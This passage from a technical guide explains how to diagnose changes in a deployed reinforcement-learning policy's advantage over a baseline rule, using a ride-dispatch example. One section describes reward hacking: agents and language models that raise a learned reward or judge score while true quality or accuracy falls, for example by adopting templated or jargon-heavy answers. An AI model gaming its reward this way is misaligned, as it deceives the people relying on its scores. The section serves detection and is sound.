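Running a frozen copy of the policy on its own random share of cases separates the effect of updates from other causes. If the frozen copy keeps its lead over the rule while the updated policy's lead changes, the updates are responsible. If the frozen copy's lead changes, something other than the updates is responsible, even if the updated policy still seems to perform well.

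Puffer's frozen copies of Fugu are an example. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that, over almost three years, the daily retrained Fugu had 0.17 per cent better picture quality and spent 4.17 per cent less time stalled than a version frozen in February 2019. Retraining therefore couldn't explain a large change in Fugu's lead over BBA. A frozen copy is harder to use where only one policy can run at a time. Luo and colleagues say they had no time to compare versions of their policy during the three-month cooling experiments, because each version would have needed to run in many kinds of weather.

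Overrides change which actions are carried out without changing the policy. In the cooling experiments, the building's software checked each action for safety and could alter it before passing it to the equipment. People can override a policy too, and they may do so more often when its decisions look strange.

Suppose the dispatch company's staff lose confidence in the learned policy on one in five of the evenings assigned to it, and use the nearest-driver rule for the whole evening instead. The evenings assigned to the learned policy then average 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96, so the gap appears to be 16. If the staff picked those evenings regardless of conditions, dividing 16 by 0.8 would recover the true gap of 20. But staff are more likely to step in on difficult evenings, so discarding those evenings would leave the learned policy with an easier set than the rule had.

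A change in overrides counts as a change in transition dynamics under the earlier definition, because it happens after the policy has issued its action. But it may reflect only how much the staff trust the policy, and retraining on new city data wouldn't fix that. The company should record both the action that each policy issued and the action that took place. If staff override 10 per cent of the learned policy's assignments and 1 per cent of the rule's, the company should find out why before concluding that the city has changed.

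### The scale of the rewards

Now suppose the company halves all its fares and its waiting charge. The learned policy earns 50 and the rule earns 40. The gap falls from 20 to 10 but the ratio stays at 1.25, as in the earlier example where demand fell by 30 per cent. This is a shift, because the reward mechanism has changed. But the smaller gap is not evidence that the learned policy works less well than before, because both policies make the same assignments and every reward is half as large.

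The smaller gap still matters for the budget. If the neural network costs 12 points more per evening to run than the rule, it was worth running when it earned 20 points more, but the gap is now too small to cover the extra cost.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ratio of the two returns, and adding the same amount to both returns doesn't change their difference. The table shows what happens if the company instead has to pay a fixed licence fee each evening, whichever policy is running.

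| Change | Learned policy | Simple rule | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1.25 |
| All rewards halve | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Licence fee of 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Licence fee of 79 | 21 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Licence fee of 90 | 10 | −10 | 20 | −1 |

The fee is unrelated to which driver goes where, and the gap correctly stays at 20, but the ratio rises to 21 as the rule's return approaches zero, then turns negative. Even without a fee, a ratio is unreliable when the rule's average is close to zero. If that average is 1 with a standard error of 3.6, the true ratio could be very large or negative.

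Ratios work best when the measure has a natural zero, such as energy use. Luo and colleagues' reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step, so a saving of 9 per cent has a clear meaning. The dispatch reward is the fares minus a waiting charge, so its zero point depends on the size of that charge.

When both returns are comfortably positive, the company can also do the difference-in-differences calculation with logarithms:

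log(50 ÷ 40) − log(100 ÷ 80) = 0

The result is zero because the ratio hasn't changed. A company should decide before deployment whether it expects changes to multiply rewards or add to them, and choose its main measure accordingly. If it waits until the data arrive, it can pick a measure that supports the conclusion it prefers. Where prices have changed, it can also recalculate the live returns at the old prices, which in this example would give 100 and 80 again.

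### Ceilings, floors and cutoffs

A ratio doesn't help when both policies are close to the best possible result. Suppose a learned streaming policy leads the rule by 5 points on slow connections and ties with it on fast ones, where both always send the best picture. If 60 per cent of connections are slow, the overall gap is 3 points. If better home internet reduces that share to 20 per cent, the gap falls to 1 point. The learned policy still leads by 5 points on slow connections, but fewer viewers have them. Luo and colleagues' smaller savings on hot days had a similar cause.

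The gap can shrink at the other extreme too, for example during a network outage.

Comparing the gap separately for fast and slow connections would show that it hasn't changed in either group. The company should define the groups by something neither policy can influence, such as the type of connection. Download speeds during the session are a poor choice because they depend partly on the chunks the policy sends.

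The test itself can limit how low a score can go. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an agent has to drive a weak car out of a valley and loses one point per step. Many versions of the task stop an episode after 200 steps, so an agent that gets stuck can lose only 200 points. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps for one learning method. The shorter cutoffs made the method's average performance look much better and hid most of the variation between runs.

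The gap can also change if the simulator stops stuck episodes earlier than the live system does, even when the environment is the same. Suppose each step loses one point, a learned policy finishes in 100 steps in 95 per cent of episodes and gets stuck in the rest, and a rule always takes 150 steps. With a cutoff of 200 steps, the learned policy loses 105 points on average and leads the rule by 45. With a cutoff of 10,000, it loses 595 and trails by 445. Applying the same cutoff to both sets of records shows whether the cutoff caused the change, although the longer cutoff measures the policy's performance more accurately.

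### Rewards from a learned model

Everything so far assumes that someone can calculate the reward from recorded events. A company with a customer-service chatbot can't calculate the quality of an answer from fares and minutes. It may instead use a *reward model*, a neural network that has learned from people's ratings to predict how good an answer is. The simple rule could be to send the customer the help page that shares the most words with the question. The measured gap is then

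measured gap = true gap + (model's error on the learned policy − model's error on the rule)

A scoring error that is the same for every answer cancels out of the gap. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about training, that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so errors do damage when they raise the scores of particular kinds of behaviour. A policy trained to get high scores will tend to adopt those kinds of behaviour, and the rule won't, because it wasn't trained on the scores.

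*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A program gives one of three answers, and the reward model's score is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | Share before training | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
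| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward model looks useful because it correctly scores the first answer above the second, and those two make up 98 per cent of the total. But a policy that maximizes the score will always give the third answer, which raises the average score from about 0.55 to 0.64 and lowers average quality from about 0.74 to 0.40.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) includes an early demonstration with real agents. Researchers trained a reward model for an Atari video game, froze it, and then trained a new agent from scratch to maximize the model's output. During training, the return according to the reward model rose while the actual game score plummeted. A company that uses a reward model usually has no true score to compare it with.

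The same pattern appears in more recent experiments with language models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions. The reward came from a cheap general-purpose language model instructed to mark each answer against a list of criteria, rather than from a model trained on ratings. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much to run, marked the same answers to a separate set of test questions.

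Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that is always too generous or too strict would only move its whole curve up or down, which couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the answers change, so they also looked at the answers, which had become more like templates. For example, a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary could satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" whatever the summary contains.

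*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model for legal questions that failed much earlier. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. That test is small, but accuracy also fell on a larger test of 320 questions. After training, the model got 141 of them wrong that it had previously got right, and improved on only 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

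These policies changed as they trained. If the company's chatbot keeps training on a frozen reward model, its measured lead over the rule can grow while its answers get worse. A fixed chatbot can't learn new ways to exploit the reward model, but the error in its score can still change. Customers may start asking about a subject that the reward model scores inaccurately. Or the company may update the reward model so that it no longer rewards empty summaries. The chatbot's score then drops and the rule's doesn't, so the gap shrinks even though the customers and the answers haven't changed.

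This creates a dilemma, because updating the reward model is also one of the remedies. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting new human ratings while the agent trains, so that people can correct the errors the agent exploits. For monitoring, the company can keep every old answer and rescore it with each new version of the reward model, so that both gaps come from the same version.

Rescoring doesn't show whether that version of the reward model is right. To check this, people have to rate a random sample of answers from both policies and both periods, without knowing which policy produced them. If the reward model shows the chatbot's lead growing and the human ratings show it shrinking, the company should trust the ratings, as long as the sample is large enough and the raters can judge the subject.

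### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks, which mostly need existing records, come first.

1. Confirm that the company assigned cases at random, that the policies didn't interfere with each other, and that the deployment code and reward logging work.
2. Compare the current versions of both policies, the reward formula and any episode cutoff with those used for the reference gap. For a policy that is still training, use a frozen copy.
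3. List the inputs that each policy receives in each environment, and compare how often staff or safety software overrode each policy.
4. Plot the rule's decisions on live data to see whether it still behaves as intended.
5. Look at both returns, their ratio if neither is near zero, and the gap within easy and difficult cases.
6. Measure the reference gap again in the training environment, using new cases and the policy that the company actually deployed.
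7. Score both policies on the training measure and the live measure in both environments.
8. If a reward model supplies the scores, use one version for all of them and have people rate a random sample.

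## Which part of the deployment environment changed?

A company can test each of the five components separately by checking whether it still produces the same output from the same input as it did in training. Some tests need only old code and existing logs, while others need a second sensor or many matched records. This order starts with the tests that are easiest to run.

| Component | Data | Test |
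|---|---|---|
| Reward mechanism | Logged events and rewards | Recompute the rewards with the training-time code |
| Policy implementation | Logged observations and actions | Run the training-time build on the same observations |
| Initial states | Snapshots from the start of each episode | Two-sample test, or a classifier |
| Observations | A second source for the same facts | Compare the sensor with an independent one or a known target |
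| Transition dynamics | Logged states, actions and next states | Compare one-step prediction errors at matched states and actions |

The order is based on reasoning about the resources each test needs, not on an experiment. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) notes that deployed systems often face several kinds of change at once, so the company should finish the list even if an early test finds a change.

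The inputs have to be the same because the average reward can change even when the company calculates rewards exactly as before. If a bridge closes and riders wait longer, for example, the average reward per trip falls. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) makes the general point that a variable's distribution can change even when the mechanism that produces it has not, so a comparison meant to detect a changed mechanism has to hold the variable's direct causes fixed. For rewards, that means comparing the same trip after the same wait.

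### Splitting the gap by time, place and case

Before running any of these tests, the company can use the returns it already has to find out when, where and in which cases the gap changed.

A gap that drops overnight on the date of a software release points to the company's own code. A gap that was wrong from the first day points to the simulator, and a gradual decline suggests that riders or drivers are changing their behavior. Wibowo and colleagues date a fall in performance by comparing the averages in windows before and after each candidate date. A company could do the same with the gap.

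Location also helps identify what changed. If the gap falls in every city on the same day, shared software is a more likely cause than roadworks. Within one city, location is a less reliable clue, because districts share drivers and a closed bridge can cause long waits far from the river.

The company can also split the gap by type of case, as with the fast and slow video connections earlier. Suppose the learned policy leads the rule by 30 points on easy evenings and trails it by 10 on hard ones. If 75 per cent of evenings are easy, the overall gap is

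0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × (−10) = 20

If only 25 per cent are easy, it is

0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × (−10) = 0

The overall lead has disappeared because hard evenings have become more common, though the gap on each type of evening is the same as before. The reason for the increase shows which part of the environment changed. If the evenings are hard because few drivers are on the road at four o'clock, the initial states have changed, but if they are hard because requests surge at seven, the transitions have changed.

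The overall gap could also be 0 with 75 per cent of evenings still easy, if the lead on easy evenings fell from 30 points to about 3. In that case the company should look for the cause in the logs of easy evenings.

Splitting the evenings into groups takes a lot more data. With the variation assumed earlier, detecting a 10-point change within one group takes about 251 evenings of each policy in that group, so four groups of equal size would need about 1,000 evenings of each policy in total. Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm, just as daily checks do, so it is better to choose a few groups in advance and confirm any finding on new evenings.

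### Recomputing the rewards

Suppose the log for one trip shows a fare of 12, a wait of six minutes and a reward of 6. The training-time code subtracts 0.5 for each minute of waiting, so it computes a reward of 12 − 6 × 0.5 = 9. A penalty of 1 per minute in deployment would explain the difference, and checking a few more trips would confirm it. The calculation is deterministic, so this test needs far less data than a comparison of returns.

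This check misses changes in what the logged events mean. If the "wait" field now measures time from when a driver accepts instead of when the rider makes the request, the old code reads the new field and produces the same output as the live system. Recomputing each wait from the original timestamps would reveal the change.

Some rewards come from users' preferences rather than a formula, and *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* counts a change in those preferences as a kind of reward change. If riders become less patient but the company keeps its old waiting charge, every recomputed reward will still match the original, and only complaints, ratings or lost customers will show that the charge no longer reflects what riders want.

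### Replaying the policy's decisions

To check whether the policy implementation changed, the company runs the training build on logged observations and compares its actions with those taken live. If the policy always picks the highest-scoring action, the two sets of actions should match except where the top scores nearly tie. If the policy samples its actions, the company compares the action probabilities instead.

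Both builds have to receive the same logged observations. If each build ran the evening separately, one different assignment at half past four would leave a car in a different place, and later decisions would differ even if both builds would make the same decision given any other observation.

The best evidence that replay works comes from image classifiers on phones. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, describe a tool that records what a neural network does on the phone, replays the same inputs through a reference version on a workstation, and compares the outputs layer by layer. For each layer it calculates

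normalized error = root-mean-square difference ÷ (largest output − smallest output)

A sudden jump in this error shows where the two versions diverge. The accuracy of MobileNet v2, a small classifier, dropped to zero when the phone ran an 8-bit version with fast code meant for production. The error jumped at the second layer, suggesting a faulty operation there. With slower reference code, the 8-bit version's accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of the original's. MobileNet v3 failed even with the reference code, and its errors peaked at a different kind of layer.

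Mistakes in preparing the image are hard to spot because the software runs without an error message and the network still partly works. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, swapping the red and blue channels lowered accuracy by 7 to 19 points, and rotating the image by 90 degrees lowered it by 21 to 39. Feeding the network brightness values from 0 to 1 when it expected −1 to 1 could lower accuracy by about 20 points.

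Replay catches such mistakes only if the log contains the original image. If the company logs the image after preparation, both builds receive the same incorrectly prepared image and their outputs match. Qiu and colleagues therefore also record the output of each preparation step. Their networks labelled single images rather than making a series of decisions, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how much reward a policy would lose.

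To check for stale inputs, the dispatch company can also replay its log with different delays. Suppose the training-time build reproduces 70 per cent of live assignments from the positions recorded at the moment of each decision, but 99 per cent from those recorded thirty seconds earlier. The live policy is then almost certainly using old positions. A delay in the phones is a change in observations, while a delay in a queue in front of the network is a change in the implementation. Timestamps from both places would show where the delay arises.

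### Comparing the starts of episodes

To test whether the initial states differ, the company compares simulated and live snapshots of the city at four o'clock. For a single number, such as how many drivers are free near the airport, an ordinary two-sample test is enough. For a whole map, the company can train a classifier to tell simulated snapshots from live ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can't beat chance on new snapshots, except by luck. On 200 new snapshots, half from each set, luck would rarely produce an accuracy above about 57 per cent.

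The classifier may be highly accurate for reasons that have nothing to do with driving, though. For example, the simulator might round every position to the nearest ten metres, or the live snapshots might include a date. The company should find out which features the classifier relies on and remove the irrelevant ones.

The dispatch service also never fully resets. At four o'clock, cars are wherever the afternoon's dispatching left them, so a new afternoon policy can change their starting positions. Video sessions are easier to compare because each begins with an empty buffer.

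Comparing all the states in the log would be misleading, even though it would provide thousands of times more data than one snapshot per evening, because several components can change which states a policy visits. By nine o'clock, cars might be in unusual places because the evening began with fewer drivers, phone positions arrived late, rounding changed some assignments, or a bridge closed. A change in rewards normally doesn't affect which states the policy visits, unless the policy keeps learning or takes its past rewards as an input.

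*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) infers changes in dynamics from the sequences of states that a fixed policy visits. The paper argues that if nothing in the environment or the policy is random, new states under an unchanged policy mean that the dynamics have probably changed. The inference is sound as long as the initial states, the sensors and the implementation are the same as before, so a company should check those first.

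### Checking the sensors, and the mirrored camera

To test observations, the company needs a second source for the same fact. A toll gate records when a car passes, and the company can compare that time with the position from the driver's phone. If positions arrive thirty seconds late, a car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour will appear 300 metres behind the gate as it passes.

Known targets are cheaper but can miss a fault. For example, a phone left at the depot wouldn't reveal the thirty-second delay, because it hasn't moved in that time. An independent sensor can also share the fault, for example if the toll gate and the phones take their time from the same wrong clock.

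Comparing observations with older observations is no substitute for a second source. In Wibowo and colleagues' mirrored-camera example, the agent's usual starting side changes and the camera begins to swap left and right, so the new observations can look like the old ones despite both changes.

| True side | Side in the camera image | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7 | 0 |
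| Left | Right | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right | Right | 0.3 | 0 |

The image shows "left" with probability 0.7 in both periods, so a two-sample test on the images at reset would not detect the change, however many episodes the company collected. With an independent sensor, the company would see the agreement between the true and reported sides fall from 100 per cent to zero. Wibowo and colleagues argue that changes in different components can never cancel in the full joint distribution of states, observations, actions and rewards, and can appear to cancel only when part of it is hidden.

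When the agent moves, the motion looks mirrored. A robot with an accurate camera and a reversed motor would produce the same images, but its fault would be in the transitions, so the company still needs the second sensor to tell the two cases apart.

### Comparing transitions

The test for transition dynamics comes last because it depends on accurate states and actions. Like some of the detectors described earlier, it uses a model trained on the old data to predict the next state, and measures the model's errors on live data. If the model predicts that a trip across the river will take eight minutes and such trips now take twenty, the dynamics of the crossing have changed.

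The comparison has to match states and actions because the outcomes of some are harder to predict than others. Suppose the model is off by one minute on trips in the centre and by four on trips to the airport. If airport trips rise from 10 to 40 per cent of the total, the average error rises from 1.3 to 2.2 minutes with no change in traffic. Comparing each type of trip separately avoids mistaking this rise for a change in traffic. Where the old data contain no similar case, a large error shows only that the model is extrapolating.

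Missing variables are harder to deal with. If the log doesn't include rain, and a wet autumn follows a dry training period, trips will take longer at what look like identical states and actions, even though rain affects traffic the same way as before. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes real changes in a mechanism from apparent changes caused by hidden variables or by selection, where only certain cases enter the data. Selection could also mislead the dispatch company. If riders with long pickups start to cancel and the log keeps only completed trips, recorded pickups will get shorter even though traffic is no faster.

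### Changes that leave no trace in the logs

A robot can lose strength in a joint that it barely uses for its current task, and nothing in its logs will change. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) calls such a change dormant. Formally, the faulty and healthy systems produce exactly the same distribution of trajectories under the current policy, so collecting more trajectories with that policy can't reveal the fault. The fault matters only when the next task needs that joint.

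Their remedy is to make short test movements, each of which exercises one part of the system. Let r be the recorded response minus the response expected from a healthy system, and let h be the difference that a known fault in that part should make. The score for the test is

score = (r · h) ÷ ‖h‖

where r · h multiplies the two sets of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. A high score means that the response departs from normal in the direction the fault predicts. The method sorts scores into a few categories and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of a fault in each part. It then picks the next test by how much it should improve later decisions for its cost.

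With invented numbers, suppose a fault in the second joint has a prior probability of 10 per cent. A weak response to the test has a probability of 0.9 if that joint is faulty and 0.05 if it isn't. After one weak response, the probability of the fault is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67

and after a second independent one it is about 0.97. Two deliberate movements can therefore find a fault that months of ordinary logs would miss. However, Nguyen and Huynh assume that at most one mechanism has changed, which would exclude the mirrored camera. They also need a model that predicts what each fault would look like.

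The simple rule provides some of this testing without additional experiments, because it takes actions that the learned policy avoids. If the learned policy rarely sends cars across the river and the nearest-driver rule often does, evidence of a closed bridge is more likely to appear in the rule's logs.

### Simple rules as probes

A company can also run several rules that read different inputs. In an invented example, a phone update has delayed all car position data.

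| Rule | Input | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the nearest driver | Phone positions | 80 | 66 |
| Send the driver whose last drop-off was nearest | Trip records | 72 | 72 |
| Send the driver who has been free longest | Trip records | 60 | 59 |

Only the rule that uses phone positions is doing much worse than before, so the phones are the first place to look for the change. If a busy bridge had closed or the waiting charge had doubled, all three would probably be doing worse.

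This argument is based on how the rules work, and none of the studies described here tests it as a method of diagnosis. Its premise has some support. *Reward as Observation* (2026) trains policies that take only past rewards and actions as input, then swaps the colours in their environments. Over 50 trials, average performance was practically the same with either set of colours. Such policies also worked without retraining when moved from a flat car-racing game to a three-dimensional version with the same dynamics. These results are unsurprising, since a policy can't react to a picture it never receives, but this insensitivity is what makes a probe useful.

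The results are harder to interpret because rules usually differ in more than their inputs. The nearest-driver rule relies on short pickups, so slow side streets might hurt it more than the others even if its location data were perfect. The first two rules in the table make a better pair, since both look for a nearby driver and differ mainly in where they get the location. A toll-gate check on the phones would still be stronger evidence than either.

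The company also has to run each rule enough times to detect a change in its return. If the return has a standard deviation of 40 and the company knows the earlier average precisely, detecting a drop of 14 for one rule takes about 64 evenings. Testing three rules would take 192 evenings in one city, but a large streaming service could run 192 sessions in minutes.

### Can the size of the loss identify the change?

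Recent tests of robot policies suggest that a loss in performance doesn't reliably show which kind of change caused it. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) runs fourteen policies on the same 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks, with and without a change partway through. All fourteen did worse with the change. MolmoAct2 fell from 80.3 to 66.9 per cent success, and π0.5 from 79.7 to 65.7.

*CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a related benchmark, finds that the most harmful type of change differs from policy to policy. Changes present from the start of an instruction lowered the success rate by 6.0 to 13.1 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 9.9 points for changes that arrived while the robot was moving. An 8-point drop could therefore come from different changes in different policies, or from the same change at a different time.

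Wibowo and colleagues take another example from the Robust Gymnasium benchmark. Random noise of a fixed size reduced a running robot's return by 84 per cent when added to the observations and by 34 per cent when added to the actions. They caution that equal amounts of noise need not be equally severe changes. Weaker noise in the observations could presumably also have reduced the return by 34 per cent.

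A company can still build a rough guide for its own two policies by introducing one likely change at a time in the simulator, such as late positions or a closed bridge, and recording how both returns change. If the simulated delay reproduces the live losses of the learned policy and the rule, the phones are worth checking early. A match wouldn't prove that the phones caused the losses, because another change could produce the same losses.

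### Methods that search for the cause

Researchers have automated parts of this work, usually in order to repair a policy rather than to explain its failure. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, ask the user for help. Their example is a household robot that trained on ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner may not be able to tell whether the glass, the mug's location or the coffee table caused the crash. The method works as follows:

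1. The user watches the failure and demonstrates the task once.
2. Software edits the scene, for example by changing the material or colour of an object, and runs the policy on each edited version.
3. It looks for the smallest number of edits that makes the policy's actions match the demonstration closely at every step. Here, changing glass to ceramic is enough.
4. The user says whether the material should matter for the task.
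5. If it shouldn't, the software creates copies of the demonstration with other materials and trains the policy on them.

The fourth step separates two possible shifts that look the same in the robot's data. If the owner wants any mug, the new material is a scene change the robot should ignore, but if the owner considers a glass mug a cup instead, the robot has the wrong goal. In user tests on three simulated tasks, Peng and colleagues found that the edited examples helped people identify irrelevant features more accurately, and that the policies then needed fewer demonstrations.

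The search needs a list of features that might have changed and software that can edit them. It also tries every combination of options, and one of the test environments has 29 shapes and 81 colours, which makes 2,349 combinations for a single object. Because the edits apply only to the scene, the search could not identify a weak motor as the cause.

*AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) instead learns a separate description of each kind of change. It trains a model on several environments at once. The environments share most of the model, but each has its own change factors, which are a few numbers that describe its transitions, observations and rewards separately. In a new environment, the software estimates only these numbers and adjusts the policy accordingly.

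Huang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the data are enough to identify which state variables have new dynamics and whether the reward function has changed. The proof assumes the software observes the true states, so it doesn't cover a faulty camera. In experiments, they adapted a pole-balancing policy using only 50 samples from the new environment. When gravity changed to a value within the training range, the adapted policy scored 2,218 on average, compared with 1,099 for a fixed policy trained on all the earlier environments together and 2,486 for one trained entirely in the new environment. Outside that range, the three scores were 508, 205 and 694.

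These scores measure how well the policy adapted, not how often the change factors identified the right cause. The model also learned from 10,000 trials with random actions in each earlier environment. A dispatch company with one simulator and the logs of a fixed policy would have much less varied data to learn from.

Work outside reinforcement learning compares two datasets directly. *iSCAN* (2023) identifies the variables whose mechanisms differ between them, assuming that each variable is a function of its causes plus random noise. In one of its illustrations, one variable keeps the same cause but responds to it differently, and another starts to depend on a different variable. Such a method might show from dispatch logs that pickup times now respond differently to distance. Hidden variables and selected cases could still cause errors.

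Some researchers try to adapt to changes without diagnosing them. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) studies a learner that goes through a series of deployments. A few rewards or transitions may change between deployments, and the learner isn't told which. It selectively reuses old data to keep its losses small. This setting doesn't cover changes during a deployment, such as a bridge closing.

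Combinations of changes remain the hardest case. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), a research plan for monitoring deployed models, limits its diagnosis stage to a single component at a single point in time. Wibowo and colleagues (2026) still describe finding an unknown source of change from interaction data as an open problem. They say researchers first need to establish when such data can identify the source at all, and whether it can distinguish a change in one component from changes in several.

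## How much of the lost reward does each change explain?

Suppose the dispatch company's tests find that a bridge has closed and that a phone update makes car positions arrive thirty seconds late. The learned policy used to lead the nearest-driver rule by 20 points per evening and now trails it by 10. Either change could account for most of the 30 lost points, and the company needs to know which one matters more before it spends a month on repairs.

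The size of a change is a poor guide to how much reward it loses. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel, and added five data faults to twelve weeks of real records. In week 6, the software failed to find the profiles of a substantial share of users, but fixing this would hardly have improved the predictions. Fixing a much less noticeable fault, in how the software labelled payment methods, would have helped most.

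*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the *reality gap*, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, which is the difference in how well the same policy does in them. Tests of individual components measure the reality gap, so dividing the lost reward among the changes takes another experiment.

### Replacing one component at a time

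The company can start with the training simulator and make it more like the live city in steps:

1. Run both policies in the unchanged simulator and check that the gap is still 20.
2. Fit a new version of each changed component to live data. Here that means travel times with the bridge closed and the delay in car positions.
3. Put one new version into the simulator, leave everything else alone, and run both policies on the same requests.
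4. Do the same with the other change, then with both together.

The company doesn't need to fit changes in the reward formula or the policy's implementation, because it can run the live code in the simulator. To estimate each remaining component, it should use data that the other changes haven't distorted. Leest and colleagues, for example, estimate changes in the mix of customers only from records that the known data faults didn't affect. The dispatch company could take travel times from toll gates instead of from the late phone positions.

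Here are some invented results.

| Replaced in the simulator | Learned policy | Simple rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Dynamics | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Observations | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| Both | 55 | 65 | −10 |

The closed bridge alone lowers the gap by 15 points, and the late positions alone lower it by 8. Together they lower it by 30, which is 7 more than the sum, because each change makes the other worse. A late position may show a driver on the wrong side of the river, which causes an error of eight minutes when the bridge is open and twenty when it is closed.

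### Dividing the loss

If the company replaces the dynamics first, the gap falls from 20 to 5 to −10, so each change seems to lower it by 15 points. If it replaces the observations first, the gap falls from 20 to 12 to −10, so the observations seem to lower it by only 8 points and the dynamics by 22. The company could therefore use the same four simulations to attribute either 50 or 73 per cent of the loss to the bridge, depending on the order.

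The *Shapley value*, which comes from a 1953 paper on dividing the proceeds of cooperation between players, averages a component's contribution over every possible order:

dynamics: (15 + 22) ÷ 2 = 18.5

observations: (15 + 8) ÷ 2 = 11.5

Each change gets the loss it causes alone plus half of the extra 7 points, so the two values add up to the full loss of 30. The equal split is a convention, since no measurement could show which change caused a loss that needed both.

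For n components, let v(T) be the fall in the gap when the company replaces every component in the set T. The Shapley value of component j is

φⱼ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(T and j) − v(T)]

The sum covers every set T that leaves out j, including the empty set, and |T| is the number of components in T. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in T come before j. A component that never affects the gap gets zero, and one whose change helped the learned policy relative to the rule can get a negative value.

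The company can also apply the formula to each policy's return. Of the learned policy's 45 lost points, 30 are due to the dynamics and 15 to the observations. Of the rule's 15 lost points, 11.5 are due to the dynamics and 3.5 to the observations. Subtracting the rule's values from the learned policy's gives 18.5 for the dynamics and 11.5 for the observations, as before. This breakdown is useful because a change that lowers both policies' returns by the same amount gets a Shapley value of zero for the gap, even if it accounts for most of the loss.

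With five components, each either old or new, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Running each policy for 1,000 evenings in every combination would take 64,000 simulated evenings. With the variation assumed earlier and a correlation of 0.8 between paired returns, each gap would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. If earlier tests show that three of the components haven't changed, only four combinations remain.

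*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an alternative that uses a single order, changing causes before their effects. This would need even fewer gaps, only six for five components. Such an order exists within one step of the dispatch problem, because the phones report positions before the cars move, but not over a whole evening. The traffic at five o'clock affects the positions that phones report at six, which affect the next assignments. Averaging over orders is therefore easier to justify here.

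### Checking the total

The values mean little unless the simulator with all the replacements reproduces the live gap. If the live gap were −14 and the fully altered simulator gave −10, the replacements would explain 30 of the 34 lost points. The company should report the other 4 as unexplained rather than divide them between the two known changes.

A remainder of 4 points could be chance, because the live gap still has a standard error of about 3.6 points after 251 evenings of each policy. A remainder of 15 points would be much harder to dismiss, and could come from a change that nobody has found, a badly fitted component, or a confound such as a retuned rule. In week 8 of the music-service example, Leest and colleagues' reconstruction missed a sharp drop in the model's performance. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons the researchers didn't establish.

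The simulated returns of both the learned policy and the simple rule should match the live ones, as should the gap between them. Even then, two errors may cancel, for example if the simulated traffic is too slow and the simulated positions are too fresh. The timing of the changes can provide a further check. If the phone update came out months before the bridge closed, the live gap during those months should have been about 12.

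For this experiment, the simulator must accurately model whatever affects the two returns, but it doesn't have to copy the city in every detail. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* argues that exact replication is neither practical nor necessary for moving a policy from simulation to the real world.

### Methods for predictive models

The replacement experiment adapts methods from predictive modelling, where a model makes one prediction per case. In *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues split a dataset into mechanisms, each describing how one variable depends on its direct causes. They then replace old mechanisms with new ones and average over the orders of replacement, as above.

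The method was first tested on simulated data with two to five variables, where the right answers were known. Fitting the mechanisms with linear regression, which was the correct form, gave estimates very close to the truth. With gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method, the errors grew as the changes got larger. A dispatch company with a poor model of traffic could therefore divide its loss wrongly among the changes, even if it did every later calculation correctly.

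They also used American census records from 1994 to study why more men than women earned over $50,000 a year. In their model, education affects occupation, and both affect income. Nearly all of the difference came from men and women with the same level of education having different occupations. The model can't show why their occupations differed, and the effect of anything it leaves out, such as working hours, is counted as part of one of its three mechanisms.

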